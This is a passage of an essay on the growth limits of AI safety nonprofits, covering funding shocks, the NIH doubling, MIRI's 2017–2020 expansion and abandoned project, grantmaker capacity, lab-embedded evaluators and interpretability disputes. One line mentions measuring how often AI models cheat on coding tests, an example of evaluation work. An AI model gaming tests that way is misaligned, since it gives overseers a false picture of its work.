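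A crash could hurt a nonprofit with six months of runway, because donors who have just lost most of their wealth may well postpone their giving while they work out what they can afford. Over a decade, a crash may matter less than it seems. After an 80% fall, the Anthropic founders' pledge would still be worth about $22 billion, roughly twelve times what all the funders in Manifund's bulletin expect to give this year. One of Chen's respondents also suggested that safety funding may be worth much less in a world where AI has stalled.

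Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, was one of the largest new donors to AI safety. By September 2022, the FTX Future Fund had committed about $160 million to various causes. That November, customers rushed to withdraw their deposits and FTX went bankrupt within days. The fund's staff resigned and warned that it would be unable to honor many of its grants. Redwood never received its $6.6 million. Organizations that had already received grants faced the risk that the bankruptcy lawyers would demand the money back.

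After FTX collapsed, its grantees all turned to the same few remaining funders. Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments in the part of its giving that included AI safety while it worked out how much more selective it would have to be, so even a nonprofit that had never received money from FTX could have its next grant delayed.

FTX was a fraud, for which Bankman-Fried was sentenced to 25 years in prison, and a fall in the price of real companies would probably leave donors with more than FTX's collapse did. In both cases, though, donors' ability to keep their promises depends on the value of their assets. Runway should therefore include only money the nonprofit has already received. If the twelve-person nonprofit had received $10 million of its $20 million and been promised the rest in a year, the 25-person plan would start with a runway of one year. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a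 charity for wild animals, told Pollard that people in effective altruism, the movement to which Bankman-Fried belonged, have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder.

### The doubling of American medical research

American biomedicine is the best-known case of a research field that received a lot of money quickly. Between 1998 and 2003, Congress doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, from about $13.6 billion to about $27 billion. Universities built laboratories and took on more doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers. Then the growth stopped, and over the next few years inflation reduced what the budget could buy. The success rate for research grant applications fell from about 30% in 2003 to about 20% in 2006.

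This happened even though the budget was still about twice what it had been, partly because more people were applying, including many whom the doubling had drawn in. The length of the grants explains the rest. Suppose every grant lasts four years and pays out equally in each, and the budget has been growing by 15% a year, about the rate needed to double it in five years. In the last year of growth, new grants take up 30% of the budget. The following year the budget stays the same, and the funder still owes money on the previous three years' grants. It can fund new grants only with the money freed by those that have just ended, which it awarded when the budget was much smaller. Spending on new grants therefore falls to 1/1.15³, or 66%, of the previous year's level.

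Freeman and Van Reenen (2009) argued in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* that the sudden stop in NIH budget growth after the doubling caused serious problems, particularly for young researchers, and that a more gradual increase would have been better for science. This is hard to prove because there is no comparable case in which the budget grew slowly, and the doubling did pay for a lot of research. But the fall in success rates is what we would expect from the arithmetic, and it happened in a field with many more funders and employers than AI safety has.

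A foundation can keep a grant's later payments from drawing on future budgets by setting aside the full cost when it makes the award. The need for renewals is harder to avoid, because people hired during an expansion still need salaries after it. Coefficient's AI giving is set to more than double in one year. If it then levels off at $1 billion, the nonprofits that grew on the first round of larger grants will need renewals of about the same size, leaving little for new groups or further growth.

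In global health, Coefficient Giving has openly described its increased giving as a temporary surge, meant partly to smooth funding until new donors arrive (*Request for Proposals*, 2026). A grantee that knows a surge is temporary can hire accordingly, but university laboratories in 2002 had much less warning.

### What a gap does to a research team

The NIH also provides the best evidence on what happens when a grant is merely late. *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) linked university payment records to American tax and census data. It studied laboratories that depended on a single R01, the NIH's standard grant, and compared those whose renewal came on time with those that had a funding gap of more than 30 days.

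Staff in the interrupted laboratories were 3 percentage points more likely to have no job in the United States, a 40% increase. About half of these people appeared to have left the country for good, and they became 90% less likely to publish in a given year. Those who stayed and worked there earned about 20% less than colleagues whose funding had continued. Trainees did worse than established researchers.

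The laboratories in both groups did get their money in the end, so the study is evidence that a short gap can do harm even when the funder is sure to renew. But the effect on any one small team is modest, since an extra 3 percentage points in a team of 25 is less than one person. The study also counts people who stopped working in the country altogether, whereas a safety researcher who loses a salary in San Francisco is more likely to take a job at an AI company. The nonprofit still loses that researcher, who can probably leave more easily than a biologist because the AI company will often pay more.

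Universities can sometimes cover a laboratory's salaries for a few months from other income, but an independent nonprofit has to use its own reserves or find an emergency grant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund offers faster grants outside its main rounds through about 40 people, each with a budget of $400,000 to $500,000. The 17-person nonprofit in the example spends about $570,000 a month, so one person's entire budget would cover less than four weeks of its spending.

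### Start-ups have irregular funding too

Young technology companies also live for years on a few large payments, in their case from investors, and have to decide how fast to spend them. Their founders make the same runway calculation, and many hire too quickly after a good funding round. Coefficient's Project Tailwind, which funds new safety organizations, even names its grants after startup funding rounds. It offers "pre-seed" grants of $200,000 to $2 million, "seed" grants of up to $20 million and "scale" grants of up to $200 million or more.

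Companies deal with this problem by saving. *Cash Holdings and R&D Smoothing* (Brown and Petersen, 2011) examines American companies during the stock market boom and bust of 1998 to 2002, when raising money by selling shares was first very easy and then very hard. It estimates that young firms used their cash to remove about three-quarters of the swings their research spending would otherwise have had. A nonprofit has the same reason to save as these firms, because most research spending pays skilled people, who are expensive to train and take their knowledge with them when they leave.

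Irregular income alone is a weak argument that theories of firm growth misfit these nonprofits. The stronger argument is that nonprofits have fewer ways to cope with it. A start-up that misses its targets can often still raise money by selling its shares at a lower price. A nonprofit has no shares to sell, so an unconvinced funder may give nothing. A start-up that cannot raise money at all can cut its research and try to live on sales. It can also approach hundreds of investment firms, while a safety nonprofit may have a dozen plausible funders, most of them exposed to the same share prices.

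Saving is also harder for a nonprofit than for a firm. A firm that builds up cash is saving its owners' money for their benefit. A grantmaker who sees that a nonprofit has a year's spending in the bank may reasonably decide that somebody else needs the money more. In their work on endowments, Fisman and Hubbard treat such savings as a cushion against bad years but point out that they also make managers less answerable to donors. A funder that has no sales figures to judge by may prefer to keep a nonprofit's reserves small so that its managers stay answerable.

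Donors can smooth funding themselves by committing money further ahead. Coefficient has done this for GiveWell, a charity that recommends global health programs, by committing $4.5 billion for 2026 through 2028 (Reid, 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*). A firm promise of $6.8 million for a third year would protect the twelve-person nonprofit nearly as well as the $7.4 million it holds in reserve, provided the donor's fortune lasts that long. The nonprofit could then spend most of the reserve on research during the first two years, and the number of people it could teach would limit its hiring.

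## No customers to show whether growth is working

Steady funding would let the twelve-person nonprofit hire as fast as its experienced staff could train people, but its leaders would still need to know whether the new staff were improving the research. Growing to 25 people would add $5.2 million to its annual costs. A firm could compare that cost with the extra sales. The nonprofit would have more reports, and somebody would have to read them to judge their value.

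A firm grows through a loop in which customers buy what it makes and the money pays for more staff, who make more. The loop can go wrong at any point. A bad product may sell because it has no rivals, a good one may fail because few people have heard of it, and managers may spend the money on an expansion that doesn't work. But if customers keep refusing to buy, the money runs out, whatever the managers believe about their product.

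In a grant-funded nonprofit, a funder's judgment takes the place of sales. The nonprofit can hire more staff if a funder thinks well enough of its research to give it a grant. A funder who can't assess the research may go by the leaders' reputation, the quality of the proposal or what other funders have done. A nonprofit can therefore grow while its work is useless, or shrink while its work is excellent. Most of the public would benefit from safer AI, but individuals have little reason to pay for good research because they would benefit from it anyway.

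Firms also get more reliable feedback from having many customers. Suppose 101 customers independently judge a product, each with a 60% chance of being right. The majority will be right about 98% of the time. If five independent funders are each right 70% of the time, their majority will be right only 84% of the time, even though each funder is more accurate than any customer. Real customers copy one another, so a real market does worse. But funders in a small field often know each other and ask the same advisers, so they may be no more independent than customers.

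### How well markets choose between firms

If markets reliably rewarded better firms, the more productive firms in an industry would grow faster than the rest. Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Productivity, Market Selection, and Corporate Growth*, using the records of manufacturers in the United States, France, Germany and Britain. They found that productivity explains little of the difference in growth between firms, which fits Geroski's conclusion that growth rates are mostly random.

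The contrast between firms and nonprofits is therefore smaller than the two loops suggest. A firm that doubles its staff isn't necessarily better than a rival that stays the same size, and its managers may not know whether the expansion was wise either. But these studies compare firms that sell enough to stay in business. A firm that sells nothing eventually closes unless investors keep funding it. Markets are probably better at stopping clear failures than at setting how fast successful firms should grow, and nothing equivalent stops a failing nonprofit that has a loyal funder.

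### When the people who pay are not the users

Hansmann's theory of contract failure explains why donors would accept this arrangement. *Assessing the "Contract Failure" Explanation for Nonprofit Organizations and Their Tax-Exempt Status* gives the example of famine relief abroad. The donor never sees the food arrive, so a company could keep some of the money unnoticed.

The ban on distributing profits protects donors against greed but not against honest mistakes. A research director who takes a modest salary and works every weekend may still be pursuing an idea that will never succeed. Even the protection against greed is disputed. *Rethinking the contract-failure theory* (*American Business Law Journal*, 2026) finds that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy than firms.

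Other critics of Hansmann separate nonprofits by who pays them. *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations* argues that contract failure helps explain nonprofits that serve donors but confuses the analysis of those that serve customers. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) points out that most hospitals and universities are funded mainly by revenue from their operations. A hospital's revenue soon shows whether it is attracting patients. Growth at a safety nonprofit is therefore hard to assess mainly because it has no customers, and much less because of its legal form.

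Fama and Jensen (1983) approached the same problem by looking at who bears the risk of bad decisions. A company's shareholders own whatever is left after it pays its bills, so they have a reason to watch the managers. A nonprofit has no such owners. Fama and Jensen thought this reassured donors, but somebody still has to check the managers. They argued that such organizations survive by separating the people who propose and carry out decisions from those who approve and monitor them. In a nonprofit, the board does the approving and monitoring, and it often includes donors who serve without pay.

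The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit founded in 2000, fits this description. Two unpaid members of its board in 2024, Blake Borgeson and Edwin Evans, are also among the larger donors MIRI thanked after its latest fundraiser. Donors like these have a good reason to look for waste, but they can tell whether a research program is working only if they understand the research or trust someone who does.

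### Control by selection and shared beliefs

In *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms*, William Ouchi (1979) asked how organizations can control work that is hard to assess. The answer depended on whether managers can measure what people produce and whether they understand the method well enough to tell whether people are following it properly. Ouchi gave an example of each combination.

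| | Managers can measure the output | Managers cannot measure the output |
|---|---|---|
| **They understand the method** | Moon launch: check the steps or the result | Tin can factory: check the steps |
| **They don't understand the method** | Clothing boutique: count the sales | Research laboratory: choose people carefully and rely on shared beliefs |

Nobody can write down exactly how to sell a dress, but a boutique's owner can see who sells the most. A laboratory director can't write down how to do good research or see who does it best. Watching scientists work reveals little about whether the work is good, and years may pass before anyone knows if the results matter. Ouchi thought such organizations have to hire people who already want the right things and then rely on shared values, a form of control Ouchi called a clan.

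This should slow growth, because careful selection takes time from the same people who teach new hires. Suppose the experienced staff of the twelve-person nonprofit spend 60 hours choosing each new colleague, including interviews and trial projects with applicants they reject. With the 156 hours of teaching, each hire takes 216 hours, so their 1,560 spare hours a year are enough for seven hires instead of ten. Shared beliefs also take time to form, and a team that doubles every year always has many members who have not yet absorbed them.

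Careful selection has another drawback, which this arithmetic leaves out. A group that hires people who share its leaders' view of the problem may be slow to notice that the view is wrong, even if it is quick to notice laziness.

### MIRI's expansion, 2017 to 2020

In 2016 Open Philanthropy made an unusually thorough attempt to judge MIRI's research. MIRI submitted five papers and results from the previous 18 months. Open Philanthropy had asked it to favor work by newer staff, to learn what one more hire would contribute. Four technical advisers and eight outside academics took part in the review, and one Open Philanthropy employee spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda. They concluded that MIRI had made limited progress, with output comparable to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI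 $500,000 and decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers.

MIRI had predicted that, whether or not it had made progress, the reviewers would probably be unimpressed without much longer discussions than they had time for. If MIRI was right, the review was weak evidence of whether it had made progress. Open Philanthropy also acknowledged that few people were clearly qualified to assess the work, and that Paul Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these topics longest, tended to be the most optimistic.

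A year later Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. The change came largely from an outstanding machine learning researcher's very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017). Logical induction is a method of assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, and an early version of the work was among the five results MIRI had submitted in 2016. Open Philanthropy still remained skeptical on balance because of its advisers' views.

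MIRI had planned to grow slowly to between 13 and 17 research staff and stay there. In December, MIRI (2017) announced a faster plan to hire about ten research staff over the next two years, mostly software engineers. It was starting new lines of research that needed experiments, and it expected engineers to be easier to find than researchers who could work very independently. In Ouchi's terms, part of the work had become easier to check, because MIRI could see whether a program ran. But it was still just as hard to judge whether the experiments would help anyone build safer AI. Donations passed the highest of MIRI's three fundraising targets before the end of the month.

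In November 2018, MIRI announced that it would keep most of its new research private unless it had a specific reason to publish. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) gives several reasons. Its leaders feared that some insights might help people build more powerful AI as well as safer AI. They thought half-formed ideas would be of little use to outsiders, and they wanted researchers to spend their time doing research instead of explaining it. Researchers reported thinking more freely in closed meetings. MIRI accepted that the policy would make it harder to work with outsiders who shared its interests. The policy also made it much harder for outsiders to tell whether the larger team was making progress.

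MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) reported only three additional research staff by May 2019 and forecast six to eight by the end of the year. By December MIRI had added eight, and a ninth was due to start in February 2020, which would bring the research team to 20. MIRI usually found its recruits through workshops lasting four and a half days, and it ran eight of them in 2019. One of its newest staff was on a six-month trial. The careful selection Ouchi describes evidently took a lot of work, but MIRI still came close to its target and roughly doubled its research team.

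In 2017 MIRI forecast a budget of $3.5 million for 2019, but as it grew it spent about $6 million that year. MIRI (2019) planned to add about ten more research staff by the end of 2021. In the same announcement, Nate Soares, then its executive director, reported that progress had been slower than expected. He was disappointed not to have more exciting results, but he sensed steady progress and expected better results before long.

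The following year, Open Philanthropy recommended its largest grant to MIRI, of $7.7 million. With money from a previous grant, this came to $4.38 million a year for two years, which MIRI (2020) estimated at roughly 60% of its expected budgets.

In December 2020, Soares wrote that the main project had "largely failed". According to MIRI's year-end update (2020), neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope in the project to keep it as their main focus. Soares was unsure whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the problem or a flaw in the underlying theory. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the research, and others moved to different work. MIRI held no formal fundraiser that winter because it wanted firmer plans first.

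Five months later, MIRI announced the largest donation in its history. An anonymous investor gave cryptocurrency that it sold for $15.6 million, and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave another $4.4 million, according to MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021). The table uses the tax filings from ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*.

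| Year | Income ($ million) | Spending ($ million) | Net assets at year's end ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| 2017 | 5.9 | 2.1 | 7.6 |
| 2018 | 5.7 | 3.7 | 8.9 |
| 2019 | 4.8 | 6.1 | 8.6 |
| 2020 | 7.8 | 7.7 | 9.6 |
| 2021 | 25.6 | 6.8 | 29.6 |
| 2022 | 1.9 | 5.3 | 23.8 |
| 2023 | 1.9 | 6.9 | 19.7 |
| 2024 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 15.2 |

MIRI's income more than tripled while it pursued a project that its leaders then gave up on, and more than tripled again the year after. Nobody could tell from these figures alone when the research went wrong. Two cryptocurrency gifts made up about $20 million of the 2021 total, and most of the rest probably came from Open Philanthropy's earlier grant. Both cryptocurrency donors had supported MIRI before, and MIRI has noticed that such donors tend to give more when the cryptocurrency market is booming.

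The fall in MIRI's income after 2021 is poor evidence that donors had belatedly lost confidence in its work. MIRI had plenty of money and ran no fundraiser between 2019 and 2025. It also seems to have counted the whole anonymous gift as 2021 income in its filings, although the gift's terms allowed it to spend only $2.5 million a year until 2025.

In 2023 MIRI changed what it offered donors by making policy and public communication higher priorities than research (MIRI, 2024). Its December 2025 fundraiser brought in $3.4 million, against a goal of $6 million. It then received $10 million from Moskovitz and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor, which together with the fundraiser roughly tripled its reserves, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). Because these gifts came so long after the change of strategy, they are weak evidence about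 the 2017 research.

### What customers would have changed

Suppose MIRI had been a company that planned to sell its new foundations for AI to software developers. By the end of 2019, after two years of work, it would have had little to show a buyer. Such a company might well have put off its next ten hires, but MIRI planned to go ahead with them. MIRI spent $7.7 million in 2020, only part of it on the failed project, and with a sales target it might have saved some of that money.

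A market would not necessarily have acted sooner, though. Many start-ups go years without revenue, and a biotechnology company may spend a decade developing a drug before it sells any, so its investors also have to judge unfinished research. But the drug has to pass animal studies and clinical trials, and investors know in advance what a failed trial looks like, while MIRI's donors had no agreed result to wait for. MIRI compared its privacy policy to the "stealth mode" in which some start-ups work, but those start-ups usually still have to show investors something before they pay for the next stage, and they expect to face customers eventually.

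A company whose product doesn't sell knows that something is wrong without relying on the opinion of the people who thought of the idea. It still has to work out whether the idea or the execution was bad, so customers would have been no better than Soares at explaining the failure.

If MIRI had depended on customers, it would probably also have had to stop work that funders later valued. It was writing about how to give AI systems the right goals by 2001, when there was nobody to sell this work to. Open Philanthropy's advisers were unimpressed by MIRI's recent papers, but they generally agreed that it deserved some support for having drawn attention to the problem early.

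MIRI once had customers of a sort. Between 2010 and 2012 it earned between $159,000 and $295,000 a year from services, probably largely from the Singularity Summit, a conference it helped to run. In 2013, when it turned to full-time research, this income fell to about $1,200. An organization guided by sales would have kept the conference and dropped the research, including the later work on logical induction. The value of the research is still disputed, so it is unclear whether dropping it would have been a loss.

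Another point in favor of MIRI's way of working is that its leaders stopped the project themselves, even though they had just received their largest grant and could have continued for at least another year. Redwood's contraction also began while its main funder was still supporting it. Managers of a firm with a bad product that sells well have much less reason to stop. MIRI's leaders judged their progress against how soon they expected very capable AI to arrive, and decided they were moving too slowly. They applied this demanding standard only after three years and after doubling the research team. A nonprofit that relies on its leaders' honesty can correct its mistakes, but it may hire many people before it does.

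### The funder's ability to judge

Between reviewing MIRI and making its largest grant to MIRI, Open Philanthropy changed how it set the size of grants to some of its biggest recipients. It formed a committee of staff and trusted outsiders, asked each member to propose how to divide a fixed budget, and averaged the proposals. Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* (2019) explains that the foundation had found it hard to decide on the right amounts, or to understand each organization well enough to provide sufficient oversight. The foundation also believed that individual donors sometimes thought its investigations had gone deeper than they had. The committee set the amount of MIRI's $7.7 million grant in 2020, and Open Philanthropy disbanded the committee in 2022.

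Averaging several opinions is sensible when nobody is sure, but a donor who gives because Open Philanthropy has given adds money without adding a new opinion. A nonprofit with ten donors may therefore have been judged independently only once.

By 2026 the money available had grown much faster than the number of people able to assess how to spend it. Muehlhauser expected a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. If Coefficient hires one fewer grantmaker, he wrote, those grants are usually delayed by a year. At 1,800 working hours a year, a grantmaker who directs $30 million has 60 hours for each million, and one who directs $100 million has 18. In the 2016 review of MIRI, one employee spent about 100 hours on a $500,000 grant, or 200 hours per million, not counting advisers' time. At that rate, Coefficient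 would need about 110 grantmakers to give away $1 billion a year. The 2016 review was exceptional, and large grants don't need proportionally more work, so this is a rough upper estimate of the staff time careful judgment might take.

Several readers disputed that grantmakers are the bottleneck. Marcus Abramovitch estimated about 1,400 full-time safety workers and 50 grantmakers, or 28 workers for each grantmaker. If a typical organization employs ten people, each grantmaker would have only about three organizations to look after, and many of their grants are renewals. A grantmaker at Coefficient replied that 1,400 was probably too low, and that it is more useful to compare the number of grantmakers with the number of people who could work in safety if funded. Abramovitch answered that a shortage of good projects might mean some grantmakers should leave to run projects themselves.

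Scott Alexander pointed to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recruits temporary grantmakers who spend a month or two allocating millions of dollars. Alexander argued that either this works and Coefficient could do it too, or it does harm and the fund should stop. Muehlhauser replied that, on at least one team, most of the new capacity would go to planning strategy and finding founders for new organizations, which takes far longer than assessing incoming applications.

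This reply narrows the original claim, because a shortage of people who can start new organizations differs from a shortage of people who can judge existing ones. The second may be easier to relieve by accepting quicker reviews. Julian Hazell, who has also worked as a grantmaker at Coefficient, thought funders were already investigating less rigorously than a year earlier. Faster reviews would get money to nonprofits such as the one in the example sooner, but they would also make it more likely that a nonprofit doubles in size because of a good proposal.

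Funders can't quickly fix the shortage by hiring, because they face Penrose's managerial limit too. Muehlhauser noted that Coefficient has successfully hired grantmakers straight out of university, but can take on only so many before it needs more experienced managers. New grantmakers may also learn slowly from experience. Someone who funds malaria nets can later find out how many people caught malaria, but someone who funds research to prevent a rare disaster may never learn which grants helped.

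The funder's ability to judge the work can therefore limit a nonprofit's growth even when its research leads have time to spare and its donors have money. More donations would not help in that case, but the nonprofit could make its work easier to assess, for example by stating in advance which results would lead it to stop hiring.

### Papers as a substitute for sales

In research, papers are the most obvious substitute for sales. They are public, other researchers can criticize them, and writing a good one used to be fairly strong evidence that its authors understood something difficult. MIRI chose to give up much of this evidence in 2018. Groups that still publish are finding that papers are now weaker evidence of their authors' understanding.

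One example comes from theoretical computer science, the field closest to much of MIRI's early work. STOC, one of the field's leading conferences, received around 800 submissions for each of the two editions before 2027. The public list for 2027, *STOC 2027 Submissions* (November 2026), showed 1,665, even though each author could submit at most five. The program committee explains in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The committee now requires a video in which an author explains the work.

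Some of the extra papers surely contain real results, since AI has recently solved several famous problems in the field. A reader can also check a proof, sometimes with a computer's help, without knowing how well its authors understand it. Safety papers often rest on experiments or informal arguments, which are harder to check this way. A funder deciding whether a nonprofit should grow also needs to know whether its staff could direct several new people, and even a correct paper is weak evidence of that if AI wrote most of it.

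If a grantmaker has to interview the authors as well as read their work, each judgment takes longer. AI may help grantmakers read faster, but it also increases the number of polished papers and proposals they receive.

### Evaluators have users

Some safety nonprofits do have users. Organizations that test AI models produce work that AI companies, governments and the public can use within weeks. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to its own employees' (*An update on independent evaluators*). In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*).

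Agreements like these provide information that MIRI's donors never had. A donor who can't follow the technical details of an evaluation can still see whether a company gives the evaluators access again, gives them more to test or changes its practices because of what they found. An evaluator that wants to double its staff can point to models it had too few people to examine.

But the companies that use these evaluations are also the ones being evaluated, and a company may prefer an evaluator that finds few problems. A nonprofit that treated such agreements as its market test could grow by becoming less critical. The terms offer some protection. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but can't veto them. OpenAI's assessors publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. Still, neither company has to keep inviting an evaluator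 whose reports it dislikes. Donors would do better to watch whether an evaluator finds real problems that the company then fixes than to count the companies that want to work with it.

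## Disagreement about what research to do

An organization that evaluates AI models can test more of them if it doubles its staff. A nonprofit whose researchers disagree about which problems matter has a less obvious use for twice the staff, because its research leads have few well-defined tasks to give newcomers. If the leads change direction, part of what the staff have learned becomes useless. People who lose the argument may also leave, sometimes to start their own organization.

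### Handing work to newcomers

A lead can write down the steps for measuring how often ten AI models cheat on a coding test and give the job to someone who started last week. This doesn't work for the question of what it would mean for a model to have goals, because working out the steps is most of the research. A newcomer can still help with that question, but only by talking with the lead often.

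In the twelve-person nonprofit, newcomers no longer need teaching after 26 weeks. Suppose instead that the work stays hard to specify, so each new researcher keeps needing three hours a week from a lead. The leads' 18 spare hours a week can then support only six such people, however slowly the nonprofit hires them, so the leads' time limits how large the nonprofit can get rather than how fast it can grow.

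A single project can become harder to hand over as it goes on. Dan Braun, an interpretability researcher, once estimated that better software tools alone could speed up the work three to five times. Braun's project then moved from toy models to real ones. Experiments that had taken less than an hour now took more than three, the results were harder to interpret, and more of the time went into deciding which experiment to run. Braun lowered the estimate to 1.5 to 2 times. Slower experiments explain part of the drop, but tools, like new staff, also help most with work that somebody has already broken into steps.

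*Explaining Heterogeneity in the Organization of Scientific Work* presents a mathematical model of academic scientists who try to publish as much as they can. In the model, scientists do best by raising money and running a large team if assistants add more to their output than they take away, and by doing the research themselves otherwise. Surveys of American faculty fit the model reasonably well. Publications are a poor goal for a safety nonprofit, but the same condition applies to it, so a larger grant won't help if a newcomer takes up more of a lead's time than their work is worth.

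### Academic fields with little agreement

Lodahl and Gordon (1972) surveyed professors and department heads in physics, chemistry, sociology and political science. They asked them to rank seven fields by how much each field's members agreed on laws, theories and methods, and the respondents' rankings largely matched. Social scientists also reported less agreement than physical scientists about what to teach. Pfeffer (1993) reviewed these results and two decades of later work in *Barriers to the Advance of Organizational Science*.

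Scientists in the high-agreement fields wanted and used more graduate assistants. Pfeffer and Langton later found that a field's level of agreement was the most important factor in whether its members worked alone, in twos and threes, or in larger groups. Both results fit the idea that agreement makes work easier to hand over.

The physical sciences also received much more money, even after Lodahl and Gordon allowed for the size and quality of departments. The most distinguished physical science departments had three times the funding of lower-rated ones, while in the social sciences the ratio was only one and a half. In low-agreement fields, departments replaced their heads more often, and grants from the National Science Foundation, an American government funder, depended more on whether a university had somebody on the advisory board. Two reviewers of the same social science paper often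 disagreed, and at most major journals their recommendations had a correlation of only about 0.25.

These findings apply only partly to nonprofits. Physicists need expensive equipment and people to run it, so their budgets and teams might have been larger even if they had agreed on less. The four disciplines also differ in many ways besides how much their researchers agree. A university department doesn't choose its own size the way a nonprofit does, and new students arrive every year whether or not anyone has a task for them.

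The finding about money clearly does not hold for AI safety, where funding has grown very quickly despite the disagreement, probably because donors think the danger is urgent. The findings about assistants and collaboration are more likely to hold, because they concern the work itself. The finding about advisory boards is somewhat worrying in a field with a few dozen grantmakers, who may rely on people they know when they can't tell which research is best.

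The sociologist Richard Whitley attributed such differences to what he called task uncertainty, in a theory summarized in *Life Science Research and Drug Discovery* (den Besten, Thomas and Schroeder, 2009). Uncertainty can be technical, when researchers don't know whether their methods work reliably, or strategic, when they don't agree on which problems are important. Particle physicists face much less uncertainty than British sociologists and depend much more on one another's results. Whitley argued that when results are predictable, managers can plan the work in advance, divide it into full-time roles and coordinate it through a hierarchy.

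Interpretability researchers can often teach a newcomer to run an established technique, but they disagree about whether the results will make AI safer. A nonprofit could hire competent staff for an interpretability project and still not know whether its growth was useful.

Whitley also thought that the growth of biomedical funding had made biomedical researchers less dependent on convincing one another. The same could happen in AI safety, since a team that loses an argument can now approach other funders. More money may make the disagreement last longer. Whitley's theory is only a rough guide, though, because den Besten and colleagues found that a Swiss project that pooled computing power for biologists was hard to fit into its categories.

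### The dispute over interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability, the most ambitious form of interpretability, tries to reverse-engineer the calculations inside a model. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved away from this goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains that the team was disappointed with the progress of ambitious work, including its own, and that most existing techniques struggle with the behavior that matters most in today's models. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda described choosing "proxy tasks", which stand in for a real safety problem and give results the team can check.

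*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that researchers who do this still have to do the extra work of looking inside a model, but compete on the same tests with simpler methods that don't require it. The work that survives is then whatever scores well, which may not explain the model.

In *Dan Braun's Shortform* (2026), Braun wished that the typical safety researcher would take on much more ambitious problems. He complained that jobs and funding discouraged this, and he thanked people whose ambitious projects had not worked out. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research replied that mechanistic interpretability had probably been pretty bad for the field, because the people working on it could have done something better. He also thought that its air of ambition had made the research worse. He was glad that the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on theory, had tried its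 approach, but he couldn't think of any ambitious direction that deserved stronger encouragement.

Braun answered with a list of ambitious work that had been worth trying, including some mechanistic interpretability, the theory of deep learning, and agent foundations (the study of what goals and agents are). Braun guessed that they disagreed about how much more valuable ambitious work is, on average, than incremental work. Experiments are unlikely to settle that question soon.

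Suppose Braun and Shlegeris were two of the leads at the twelve-person nonprofit, which had money for four more salaries. They might agree on which applicants were the most talented but disagree about whether to hire them for interpretability. If Braun thought all four would be useful there and Shlegeris thought they should work on something else, the two would put the nonprofit's growth limit at different sizes.

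They also disagreed about whether funders discourage ambition. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker who joined the discussion could quickly think of about $40 million in grants over the past year for mathematical research aimed at stronger guarantees of safety. At $400,000 a person, that would employ 100 people for a year. The grantmaker didn't claim this was enough and wanted to spend more.

Another commenter thought that only a few dozen people could seriously assess such proposals, and that most of them preferred their own research directions. In Braun's experience, funders consult the leading interpretability researchers much less often than those researchers could manage. If so, funders could partly ease this shortage by asking more people for advice.

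### What a change of direction costs

A nonprofit with a 30% chance of dropping its research direction each year has about a 34% chance (0.7³) of keeping it for three years. The 30% is hypothetical, but Redwood changed direction more than once in its first two years, and MIRI gave up its main project after about three years.

This makes slow training less worthwhile. A newcomer who receives 156 hours of teaching and later teaches others for an hour a week returns those hours in three years, but only if the nonprofit is still doing the research they learned about. The table gives the average number of hours a newcomer returns in three years, counting only full years in which the nonprofit keeps that research direction.

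| Chance of dropping the direction each year | Chance that it lasts three years | Teaching hours returned in three years |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 156 |
| 10% | 73% | 127 |
| 30% | 34% | 80 |
| 50% | 13% | 46 |

At 30%, the average levels off at about 121 hours and never reaches 156, however long the newcomer stays. The nonprofit may still be right to hire, because the newcomer also does research, which is the main reason for hiring anyone. But the leads have a reason to prefer people who need little teaching, and to teach skills that would be useful in several directions.

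The calculation assumes that a change of direction makes everything a newcomer has learned useless for teaching others, which is too pessimistic. Google DeepMind's team found that its members' skills, tools and research judgment transferred well to problems outside traditional mechanistic interpretability, though the team had just chosen to change course and so had reason to be optimistic. If half of what people know carries over, a newcomer gives back the 156 hours in a little over four years, even with a 30% chance of a change of direction each year.

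Studies have found that the further scientists move from their past work, the less impact their new work has, a pattern called the pivot penalty. *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a review of one such study, praises its data but suggests other explanations, such as the timing of rewards and changes in journals' selection criteria.

Lost expertise can't fully explain the penalty for changing fields, because *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) finds one even among applicants to doctoral programs, who have little expertise to lose. A recommendation from someone who publishes in the new field seemed to remove about three-quarters of the penalty. A nonprofit that changes direction might likewise do better with funders if a respected researcher in the new area vouches for it. But applicants who changed fields and got in were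 less likely to graduate, so some of the admissions committees' doubts may have been justified.

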